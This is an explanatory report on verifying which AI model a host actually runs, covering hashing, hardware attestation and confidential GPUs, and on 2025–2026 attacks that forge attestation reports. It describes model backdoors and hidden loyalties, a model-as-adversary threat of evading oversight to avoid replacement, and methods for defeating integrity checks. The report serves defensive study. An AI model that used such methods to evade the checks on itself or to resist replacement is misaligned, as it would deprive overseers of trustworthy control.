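# Hardware and software integrity checks for AI systems, and their relation to human inspection

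## What can be checked in a running AI system

Integrity checks for AI systems test whether a machine is running the AI model it is supposed to run, and running it correctly. In computer security, data or a computation has integrity when nothing has altered it, by accident or on purpose. Even one changed digit in a file means the file has lost its integrity. The simplest checks compare short fingerprints of files, while the most elaborate use mathematical proofs that a computer carried out a long calculation as claimed.

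Such checks matter because most people who rely on large models do not run the models themselves. A provider hosts the model in a data centre, and customers send and receive text over the internet. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 studies of these services and noted that a customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a switch to another model. Policy researchers had already taken up the wider problem of how to back up a developer's claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) grouped the methods under institutions, software and hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* has a similar list: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, evidence from the hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.

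A hospital might use a language model to summarise patient records and flag dangerous drug combinations. A developer trained the model, a cloud company runs it, and a medical regulator tested and approved one version. The hospital needs to know whether the copy answering its queries is the one the regulator tested. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, says that present-day evaluations give no firm assurance that a result came from the model in question, or that nobody changed the model after it passed.

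*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known commercial models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of three resellers. The drop in accuracy does not by itself reveal its cause. In a test that compares responses with a model's known patterns, 11 of 24 reseller endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a particular model) failed. A hospital would presumably avoid such resellers, but more ordinary hosts vary too. In an audit that Zhou and colleagues cite, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models had a different output distribution from the original models.

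### One request, from prompt to log

A doctor asks whether a patient on warfarin can take a new antibiotic. The hospital's software combines the question with the patient's record and a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the doctor never sees and that someone may have edited. Such edits can affect the quality of the answers. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words or less. The underlying model had not changed, but later tests found a 3% loss of quality, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

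An edit like that changes the text's hash, a short fingerprint of data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns any input, from one byte to many gigabytes, into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the input produces a radically different result, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains. If the hospital records the hash of the text it sent and the cloud company records the hash of the text that reached the model, the two hashes will differ if the text was altered on the way. Instructions that the cloud company adds itself have to be checked against a hash of the approved instructions instead.

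The prompt next reaches the serving software, which queues requests, loads the model and directs the chips. This software may be out of date, buggy or tampered with. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor in the model's computational graph, which is the list of operations that the software applies to the model's stored numbers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Hashing the numbers alone doesn't detect this kind of backdoor, so the verifier has to hash the graph as well. Lower in the software stack, a different driver or operating-system version can also alter the numerical results, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026).

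To compare hashes, the hospital must know the right one, which a digital signature can supply. The developer computes the signature from the software release with a secret key, and anyone can test it with the matching public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, a successful test gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified it since. A signature on a file does not show that the machine loaded that file. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what it loaded, is meant to show this.

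The weights are numbers stored in the machine's memory that, with the program that runs them, determine what the model computes. An attacker may replace them with a poisoned set, the cloud company may substitute a smaller model to save money, or a memory fault may flip a bit. Any of these changes the hash of the weights. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends periodically comparing the served model with a reference hash, but notes that this method fails during training because the weights change too often for a reference to stay valid. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a substitute model's saved arrays may have the wrong dimensions, which lets a check reject them before comparing any values.

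The developer may refuse to hand over the weights, which are worth a great deal, but it can still publish a commitment, a value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A hash of the weights file can serve as a commitment because it has two properties described in NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, so the developer cannot later pass off a different file as the original. It is also infeasible to work back from the hash to an input that matches it. If an outsider could guess the data, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis, a hospital would need to mix in a secret random number before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash both answers and see which one matches.

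The next thing to check is the arithmetic, which runs on an accelerator, a chip built for huge volumes of simple calculations. The intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing an input are its activations. Suppose activations of 2 and 3 feed one unit of the network through weights of 0.5 and 1. The unit receives 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4. If a damaged circuit flips the sign of the second product, the unit receives −2 instead, and the error carries into later layers. The weights are still intact, so checking their hash would not detect the error, and somebody has to check the calculation itself. Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim about a computation the prover (here the cloud company) and the party that checks it the verifier (the hospital, or an auditor it hires). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out that both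 must first agree on the "ground truth" of which function the machine is computing.

Two machines that correctly run the same computation can produce slightly different activations, because computers round and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Any difference changes a hash, so the verifier has to compare the activations themselves and allow a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports experiments that suggest this can work, since meaningful tampering with the weights changed the results by several orders of magnitude more than rounding did. The finding applies to the published attacks tested in those experiments, and only where the verifier recomputes the part of the model that the attacker changed.

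The software uses the final activations to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then draws one at random. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in this process. After a software change in August 2025, a step that should have found the most likely tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one. In a single answer, such a fault can look like an unlucky draw. A provider that sends every tenth request to a cheaper model is similarly hard to catch, and *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this partial substitution as invisible in any one response. Honest providers make detection harder by changing undocumented settings, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Both the fault and the substitution leave a statistical trace that appears only over many answers.

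Last, the cloud company writes a log entry. Under the scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the entry contains the input, the output, the exact model release, the code version and the seed from which the software generated its random numbers. With these, a separate server can rerun the request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. The server checks a random sample of requests, because an adversary who could predict the sample would cheat only on other requests. Rewriting an entry may leave no trace unless someone outside the company already holds a commitment to what the log contained.

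### Who might interfere

Whether any of these checks is worth having depends on the threat model, a description of who might cheat, what access they have, and what the verifier trusts without checking.

An outside attacker may break into the cloud company's servers or slip altered code into software that the company downloads. In this case the hospital, the cloud company and the developer are all honest, so the company's own checks provide some evidence unless the attacker controls the machine that runs them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) assumes an adversary who can tamper with prompts, weights and activations but cannot break the cryptography. Most schemes rely on that last assumption.

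In some cases the cloud company itself is dishonest. It owns the machines, holds the administrator's passwords and writes the log, and it has a motive to cheat because a smaller model costs less to run. A hash that the company computes and reports about itself therefore proves very little. The evidence has to rest on something outside the company's control, such as a key inside a chip or a mathematical proof. Of the 70 attack and measurement studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, only two examine providers that misreport what they serve. Customers cannot adopt any of the ten cryptographic and hardware defences in the survey without the provider's cooperation. None of the standards and regulations it covers, including the EU's AI Act, requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request.

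A dishonest developer can train a backdoor or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve some party's interests) into a model before the regulator sees it. Every hash will still match afterwards, because the regulator approved the corrupted version.

The remaining adversary is the model itself. A model working as an agent writes files and runs commands, possibly on the machine that hosts it or keeps its log. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists evading oversight and conducting cyberattacks among the capabilities that could undermine human control, and points to evidence that present systems use limited versions of such capabilities in some scenarios, for example to avoid replacement. Even when the weights are the approved ones and the computation is correct, the model's actions can disable the check, so the check has to be somewhere the model has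 no write access.

Even a crude check can catch an accidental fault such as a flipped bit, because nobody is trying to evade it. Accidental faults can still be hard to find. The first of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 began sending some requests to the wrong type of server on August 5, but the company did not start investigating until late in the month. The bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, rising to 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change elsewhere. Anthropic attributes part of the delay to its quality tests, which missed the problem because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The token-dropping bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

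### Three separate questions

The hospital wants to know three things. Is this the approved system? Did it compute correctly? Is what it does acceptable?

"The approved system" needs a definition before anyone can check it. In the Claude Code episode, two more changes degraded the product over the same six weeks: a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, and a bug that kept erasing its earlier reasoning. If a regulator had approved only the weights, every check would have passed despite these changes. Even if the approval covers the weights, program, instructions and settings, and all the hashes match, the chip can still multiply wrongly. Checking the arithmetic alone isn't enough either, because a cheaper substitute for the approved system can run without arithmetic errors.

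Zhou and colleagues put much of this into a formula. Let M\* be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually serves the requests. What they call service integrity requires, for every request x in the workload,

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) and M\*(x) are probability distributions over complete outputs, D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences. (A further condition requires the bill to match the tokens the service really consumed.) A wrong model and a faulty chip can both push the distance past ε, so a failed test on outputs does not reveal which of the two is to blame. And M\* enters the formula as a given. A dangerous M\*, faithfully served, satisfies it perfectly. Whether the model follows its provider's policies and its instructions is a separate goal in the survey, behavioural integrity, which 53 of the 120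 studies address, against 7 for service integrity.

A system that follows its written rules may still behave unacceptably. The Singapore AI Safety Institute uses an old engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs. For example, a model could follow an instruction to warn of every known drug interaction and send doctors so many alerts that they stop reading them.

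### Machine verification and human inspection

Machine verification means that a program returns pass or fail on a property that someone has stated in advance. For example, it can compare hashes for every request, around the clock. Human inspection means that a person reads something and judges it. A person has to decide, for instance, whether a summary that leaves out a patient's drinking is tactful or negligent, and might use the documentation, the test results, or the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A person can also try to look inside the network, although the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current interpretability techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties.

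A program can answer the first two of the hospital's questions, because people can write down in advance what counts as a pass. It can answer only parts of the third. For example, software can test whether any patient record leaves the hospital's network, but not whether the system gives sound advice. Some checks combine hardware with human judgment. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that hardware could let outside auditors evaluate a model without direct access to its weights. The hardware would confirm the test conditions, and people would decide what to test for.

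Each kind of check also depends on the other. A reviewer who reads a reasoning trace needs to know that the approved model produced it, and a matching hash reassures the hospital only because people at the regulator examined that version first. It is still unclear how far machine verification can go beyond confirming correct execution to confirming good behaviour, and whether people can read enough of a model's reasoning, internals and documentation to judge what machines cannot verify.

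## How a chip proves which software it is running

A hash that the cloud company reports about its own machine is weak evidence for the hospital. With attestation, the hash is stored in hardware that the company cannot reprogram, and the chip signs it with a key held inside the chip.

### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation begins with a root of trust, a hardware component that every later check relies on to work correctly. In the H100, an NVIDIA GPU for data centres, the root of trust includes a secret key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. Each chip has a different key, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by Gu, Valdez and colleagues. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier can use the certificate to tell a genuine chip's signature from one that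 the cloud company faked. Intel burns similar secrets into fuses in its processors.

The chip also needs something to sign. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it and passes the hash to the hardware. A hash recorded in this way is a measurement. The hardware keeps a running value in a register, a small store that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend the register, which means replacing its value by this rule:

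new = Hash(old || measurement)

The symbol || means that the two values are joined end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine loads its firmware, its operating system and the serving software, with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃. The register then takes three values in turn:

r₁ = Hash(0 || m₁)
r₂ = Hash(r₁ || m₂)
r₃ = Hash(r₂ || m₃)

The final value depends on all three programs and their order. A malicious operating system cannot hide its presence, because its measurement went into r₂ before it started running. To produce the approved value, it would have to find an x for which Hash(r₂ || x) equals that value, which is infeasible.

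Next, the verifier sends the machine a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce. The machine puts the nonce and the register values into a report, which the hardware signs. Without the nonce, the cloud company could save a report from a day when the machine ran the approved software and keep sending it.

The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, and confirms the nonce. It then compares the register values with reference values, which the approved software should produce. Outsiders can sometimes work out these reference values themselves. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security company CENSUS, describes building a system image from a public release of Ubuntu Linux, predicting one of the register values, and finding an exact match on a Google Cloud machine.

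The last step makes access to the model depend on the check. The developer stores its encrypted weights on the cloud company's disks, and a key server sends the decryption key only to a machine whose report passes, so a machine that fails never gets a readable copy of the model. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer writes the release policy and a separate key-release authority applies it.

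### One changed line

Suppose an engineer at the cloud company adds one line to the serving software so that it sends every tenth request to a cheaper model. When the machine restarts, the firmware and the operating system hash to the same values as before, so r₁ and r₂ are unchanged. The serving software now hashes to a different value, m₃′, and the register ends at Hash(r₂ || m₃′).

The chip signs this value as it would any other. The key server confirms that the signature is valid, the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, and the nonce is correct. But the value does not match the reference value, so the server withholds the key and the cloud company cannot decrypt the weights on its disk.

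If the company edits the report to show r₃, the signature no longer matches. If it sends last week's report, the nonce is wrong. If it signs a false report with its own key, that key has no certificate from the manufacturer. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tested similar attacks in a small experiment, and the verifier caught a swapped model measurement, a replayed report, and a false record of the system's output attached to a genuine report. The security chip was emulated in software and a hash stood in for the model, so the experiment confirms the protocol's logic but did not test real hardware.

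A harmless bug fix would fail in the same way, because a hash doesn't show what changed. Someone therefore has to review every new release and publish its reference values before the hospital's service can move to it. A regulator that takes months to approve a version might have to choose between an approved system and a patched one.

### Joining the processor to the GPU

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share one physical server. Ordinarily, the program that manages them, called the hypervisor, can read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP put a whole virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area the hardware isolates so that the server's operator cannot read or change its contents. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The processor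 can also produce a signed report of what the virtual machine loaded.

But the model's arithmetic runs on the GPU, a separate device reached over a connection that the operator can tap. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with the H100's generation of chips (Hopper), extends the protected area across that connection. It works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

As the GPU starts, each piece of its firmware must carry a valid NVIDIA signature to run. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, then opens an authenticated session with the GPU. The two agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. To send data, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both it and the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it inside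 its protected memory. Counters in the encryption stop an attacker from resending an old message.

A firewall on the GPU also blocks access by the server's operator. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) scanned the H100's control registers from the host and found that 7.94% of the fields returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. Their paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, explains that data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted and that NVIDIA relies on the firewall to protect it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's packaging to probe the wires.

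The GPU produces its own signed report, with 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The verifier checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver version, and compares them with the measurements one by one.

Neither report is enough alone. The processor's report covers the software in the virtual machine but not the state of the GPU. The GPU's report covers its firmware, but CENSUS points out that it gives no assurance about the driver that loaded that firmware, and a tampered driver could interfere with the session keys. Checking the two reports separately also leaves a gap, because the cloud company could supply them from different servers while sending the hospital's prompts to a GPU with its protections switched off.

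Intel's service for checking both devices together did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tested it in April 2025, so its engineers joined the reports by hand:

1. The client sends the virtual machine a nonce.
2. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and certificate. It requests a processor report that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the report, the nonce and the hash.
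4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end presents the same certificate.
5. The virtual machine runs the GPU's attestation and returns the result over that connection, and the client checks it against NVIDIA's attestation service.

The client has now confirmed that the GPU result came from the virtual machine whose software it has already checked. Another way to link the reports is to put the GPU check inside the measured software. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the program that serves the model starts only after a GPU verifier succeeds. The processor's report covers both the verifier and this rule, so a client that recognises the measurement can rely on the program not to start with an unprotected GPU.

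### What outsiders cannot examine

A measurement is useful only if somebody knows what it represents, and for several layers of a GPU's software, only the manufacturer does. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and its attestation tools. The GPU's firmware is closed source, as are the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver, which launch calculations and move a customer's data. Gu and colleagues could observe these components only from outside, and they label their account of how the components protect weights and user data as speculation. They also counted 1,042 register fields that the host can still read in confidential mode, and ask NVIDIA to explain what those fields do.

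CENSUS found no official way to rebuild Intel's TDX module, the code that isolates the virtual machines, so it could not confirm the module's measurement from source. Google supplied a signed copy of the firmware that starts each virtual machine, but not the source code. CENSUS also noted that Intel can derive the private keys that certify its processors' reports. Intel could therefore sign a false report that would pass every check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

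So the hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company, but it does have to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD. That may be a good trade, because a chip maker has no obvious reason to help one host save money by swapping models, and a false report would put its whole business at risk. The trade looks worse if the adversary is a government that could compel the chip maker. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), this kind of attestation works only on specific confidential-computing GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

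### What it costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than half. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a modest slowdown on H100 GPUs, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on a machine rented from Google Cloud, where the first token of an answer also arrived 21.8% later for one model and 27.8% later for another. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures, on the H200. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, got both very high and very low figures on the newer B200, depending on how they set up the software.

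| Study | Hardware (with Intel TDX unless noted) | Model and load | Throughput in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 (processor TEE not specified) | Language models, varied batch and input sizes | 4–8% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% lower |
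| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 to 64 | Overhead of 62.8%, falling to 35.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, serving software as shipped | 34–39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), tuned | About 1.5% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 3% lower |

Much of the spread probably comes from a delay that Asad and Grunseid describe. In confidential mode the GPU still calculates at full speed, but the processor has to encrypt every command it sends, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In one of their tests, a 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation. That added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. A large model serving many users has much longer steps, so the same delay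 matters less. Software can also send the commands in bundles, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

A second slowdown comes from copying each new token back to the processor. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the unpatched software made it wait. With patches, a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 lost almost no speed in most tests and 6.5% in the worst.

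The performance penalty is easy to mismeasure. Asad and Grunseid first measured a 16% penalty on a workload where the true penalty was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. They also did not time attestation or virtual machine start-up. A hospital that runs a small model for a few dozen doctors on standard software would probably lose a double-digit percentage of performance, while a large host with engineers to tune its system might lose only a few percent.

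#### Links between GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so their activations must travel between several, which is a weak point on Hopper chips. The first software releases allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. A later mode allows several, but it encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that data on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, travels unencrypted for the sake of speed. Somebody with physical access to those links could read or alter the activations, and every attestation report would still pass.

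NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid measured 11–18% less bandwidth for direct transfers between GPUs, and a delay of 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 for short messages. How much encryption slows a model depends on how the host divides the work. When they split each layer's attention calculation (the part that relates tokens to one another) between two GPUs, the penalty rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a different model, whose attention calculation they left unsplit, the penalty fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew. The penalty for training on eight GPUs was 10–13%. They did not measure traffic between separate servers, which the largest deployments also need.

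### Who offers it today

Few users of commercial AI services can ask for an attestation report. *Beyond Training*, a survey from September 2026, found that none of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offered attested inference through the interface that customers use to call their models. Google and Amazon do sell the underlying protected machines, so the survey treats the gap as a product integration problem, which a regulator could require vendors to fix within two or three years.

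Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) presents a design as early research, too preliminary to predict any product. Because some accelerators lack a confidential mode, the design puts a small loader program in an isolated virtual machine. A separate security chip measures the loader as it boots, and a key server releases keys only if the measurement is right. The loader then decrypts the data and the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has signed. For now, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the building and the hypervisor, so a customer who distrusts the cloud company would gain less from this design than from a GPU with its own root of trust.

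The design's two stated aims are to protect the weights from theft and to keep users' data private, not to prove to customers which model answered them. The longer report behind it, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), treats letting customers verify the software as optional, and notes that customers who can't verify it must trust the model's owner. The same hardware could serve the hospital's purpose, but only if the provider chooses to show customers the evidence.

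Consumer technology companies have also built services whose selling point is privacy. Apple processes some of its users' AI requests on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. Google Cloud describes extending that system to Google's data centres with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, and The Context's *Privacy Is Going Into the Silicon* (2026) dates the extension to June 2026. Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute, though *OpenPcc* (2026) calls its assurances difficult to verify. Meta's 2025 design for AI features in WhatsApp combines a TEE and attestation with a public log, according to a summary on sysdesign-wiki, a third-party site.

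More confidential inference services may be coming. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports joint work on the technology by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a service by mid-2027.

The hospital's one option now is to rent a protected virtual machine with a GPU, as Wang and colleagues did, and run a model whose weights are public. It would then choose the software, know the reference values and check the reports itself. If the regulator approved a closed model instead, the hospital would depend on the developer and the cloud company to offer attestation.

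### What a valid report does not cover

A matching measurement identifies the software but is no evidence of its quality. If the approved version has a security hole, every machine that runs it will pass. NVIDIA's list of what its confidential mode does not protect against includes vulnerable inference code and an application that logs its users' data. (Researchers have also broken the hardware protections themselves, which is a separate problem.)

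The measurement may also leave out the weights. They are usually in separate large files that the serving software loads after the machine has booted, so measuring the boot does not automatically include them. Sokolov calls measuring the model an engineering commitment that not all deployments make. The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* does measure the model. Its measured software contains a list of hashes for the weights and the model's settings, and will not load any file that does not match.

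Releasing a decryption key does not replace such a list. The key lets a machine read the approved weights, but the machine could still load a cheaper model instead, unless the measured software prevents this. The hospital should therefore ask exactly which files the measurement covers and where the approved hashes are written down.

Even a complete measurement describes only the moment of loading. Many cloud systems run under Kubernetes, a program that manages software across many servers. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and read its data, even though the hardware is working as designed. They propose releasing secrets only to the attested application, not to the whole virtual machine, and disabling the functions that copy out its memory. A fault or an attack can also change the weights in memory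 after loading. A new report would not reveal this, because the boot registers still hold the values recorded at loading.

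## How attestation has been broken

An attestation report is good evidence only if nobody outside the chip holds the signing key and nobody can alter a measurement before the chip signs it. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers broke both conditions on current Intel and AMD server processors. Some of their attacks require a cheap circuit board and physical access to the server, while others require only software that a cloud company already controls.

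### Two gaps in memory encryption

A protected virtual machine keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug in beside the processor, so anyone who can open the server can reach the wires between them. The processor encrypts what it sends over those wires. On Intel's and AMD's server chips, the ciphertext (the scrambled version) depends on only three things:

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

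Writing the same data to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot read a patient's allergy flag can still see whether it has changed since yesterday. Once the observer works out which ciphertext means "yes", they can read the flag.

The other gap is that the memory encryption does not guarantee freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker blocks a write to memory, the old data still decrypts properly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

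Designers could close both gaps by adding a counter that goes up with every write. But the processor would also have to protect the counters, and a terabyte of memory contains about 16 billion blocks of 64 bytes. Intel's earlier design for PCs guarded a protected area of 512 MB against replayed data. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel removed that protection and raised the limit to 1 TB when it moved to servers.

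AMD covers part of the gap with access control. A table in memory, the reverse map table, records who owns each page, and the hardware stops the hypervisor from putting old data back into a page that belongs to a protected virtual machine. Encryption alone could not prevent this, as Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST*. The table does not stop a device attached to the memory wires, and it works only if AMD's security processor has set it up correctly.

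### Devices on the memory wires

TEE.fail, which became public in October 2025, exploits the repeated ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment to build an interposer, a board that sits between the processor and a memory module, for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The interposer only records traffic. When Intel's software signs something, a secret number determines which entries it looks up in a table. Each entry has its own unchanging ciphertext, so the sequence of lookups reveals the number. The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine whose status was fully trusted and up to date.

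With that key, they could sign any report on any computer, with no hardware protection running. A dishonest host would need to open only one server to forge reports for all its other machines, because a verifier normally accepts any key that Intel has certified, and the certificate doesn't show who has the key now.

Trust in a GPU's report depends on the processor's report, so forging the processor's report also defeated the GPU's protection, without any attack on the GPU itself. The researchers presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it came from their own, and passed attestation while running workloads outside any TEE. In the hospital's case, the cloud company could supply a report from an idle H100 while a smaller model on another machine answered the doctors.

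On AMD's newest server chips, the same team extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes the customer's secrets, but it is less serious than forging AMD's reports.

DDRop, from September 2026, exploits the missing freshness by using an interposer to discard chosen writes, so that old data stays in memory. The interposer's parts cost $159, and it runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. On Intel TDX, trusted firmware normally blanks each new page table, a list that maps a virtual machine's addresses to locations in physical memory. If the interposer drops those writes, data that the attacker left there beforehand remains and is used as the page table. The attacker's virtual machine can then access any part of memory, including the record of its own launch measurement.

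The attacker replaces the measurement of the running software with the approved system's, and the chip signs it. The signature is genuine, and the signing key never leaves the chip. A cloud company that had altered the serving software could hide the change this way, and the key server would release the weights.

In TDX's default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory in plain text. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and they could restore the original data afterwards so that the victim's attestation status looked unchanged. TDX's stronger optional mode blocks tampering with other customers' machines but does not prevent the forged measurement, so it would protect the hospital's data from a neighbour but would not prove which model the hospital was using. The effect on AMD's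 chips is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

### Software that the host already controls

In 2026, researchers also published several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that need no physical access. Three of them, Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior, exploit the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that joins the separate pieces of silicon in AMD's processors. AMD's root of trust is a small security processor on that network, and its protections depend on its reads and writes reaching the right place. The server's start-up firmware (the BIOS) and the hypervisor can change some of the routes they take. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that AMD's threat model treats both the BIOS and the hypervisor as untrusted.

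The Fabricked attack diverts the security processor's writes while it sets up the reverse map table. Part of the table never receives its protective entries, so the hypervisor can read and change a protected virtual machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used this access to forge attestation reports. They told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD released fixes for its server chips in November and December and announced the flaw in April 2026. Its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), lists the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require in a report, so a customer can refuse machines that lack the fix.

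BreakFAST diverts the security processor's writes into the chip's control settings. The hypervisor has no permission to change these settings, but the security processor has the highest privileges on the chip, so its writes succeed. Giersfeld and colleagues used the attack to forge attestation reports and enable debug mode on two generations of AMD chips. It took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and worked every time. AMD shipped fixes in the same two months as its fixes for Fabricked. But in September, AMD (2026) removed the attestation version numbers from its BreakFAST bulletin, so customers no longer have a published value they can use to check for the fix.

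Mior diverts the traffic to a device such as a graphics card. Its discoverers believe the security processor checks its writes by reading them back. The card can return the expected values, so start-up finishes without an error. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team switched on debugging in a protected virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software. They tested one chip and consider two older generations potentially affected. AMD lists security firmware dated August 12 among its fixes, but it planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, so many machines are probably still exposed.

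StackWarp, which became public in January, lets the host take over software inside a virtual machine after it has started. The host uses an undocumented control bit to move the stack pointer, which marks where a running program keeps its temporary data and its place in the code. The attack doesn't change the attestation report, which still correctly describes what the machine loaded but no longer shows what it is running. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers also recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature. AMD began releasing new microcode (low-level instructions inside the processor) in July 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode versions that verifiers can require for most of the affected server chips.

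| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Interposer and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Stolen Intel attestation key, forged reports on any machine; secrets read on AMD | None for existing chips |
| DDRop | Interposer, hypervisor and BIOS | $159 in parts | Forged Intel reports; more limited effect on AMD | No simple software patch |
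| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | None | Forged AMD reports, full access to memory | Firmware, November–December 2025 |
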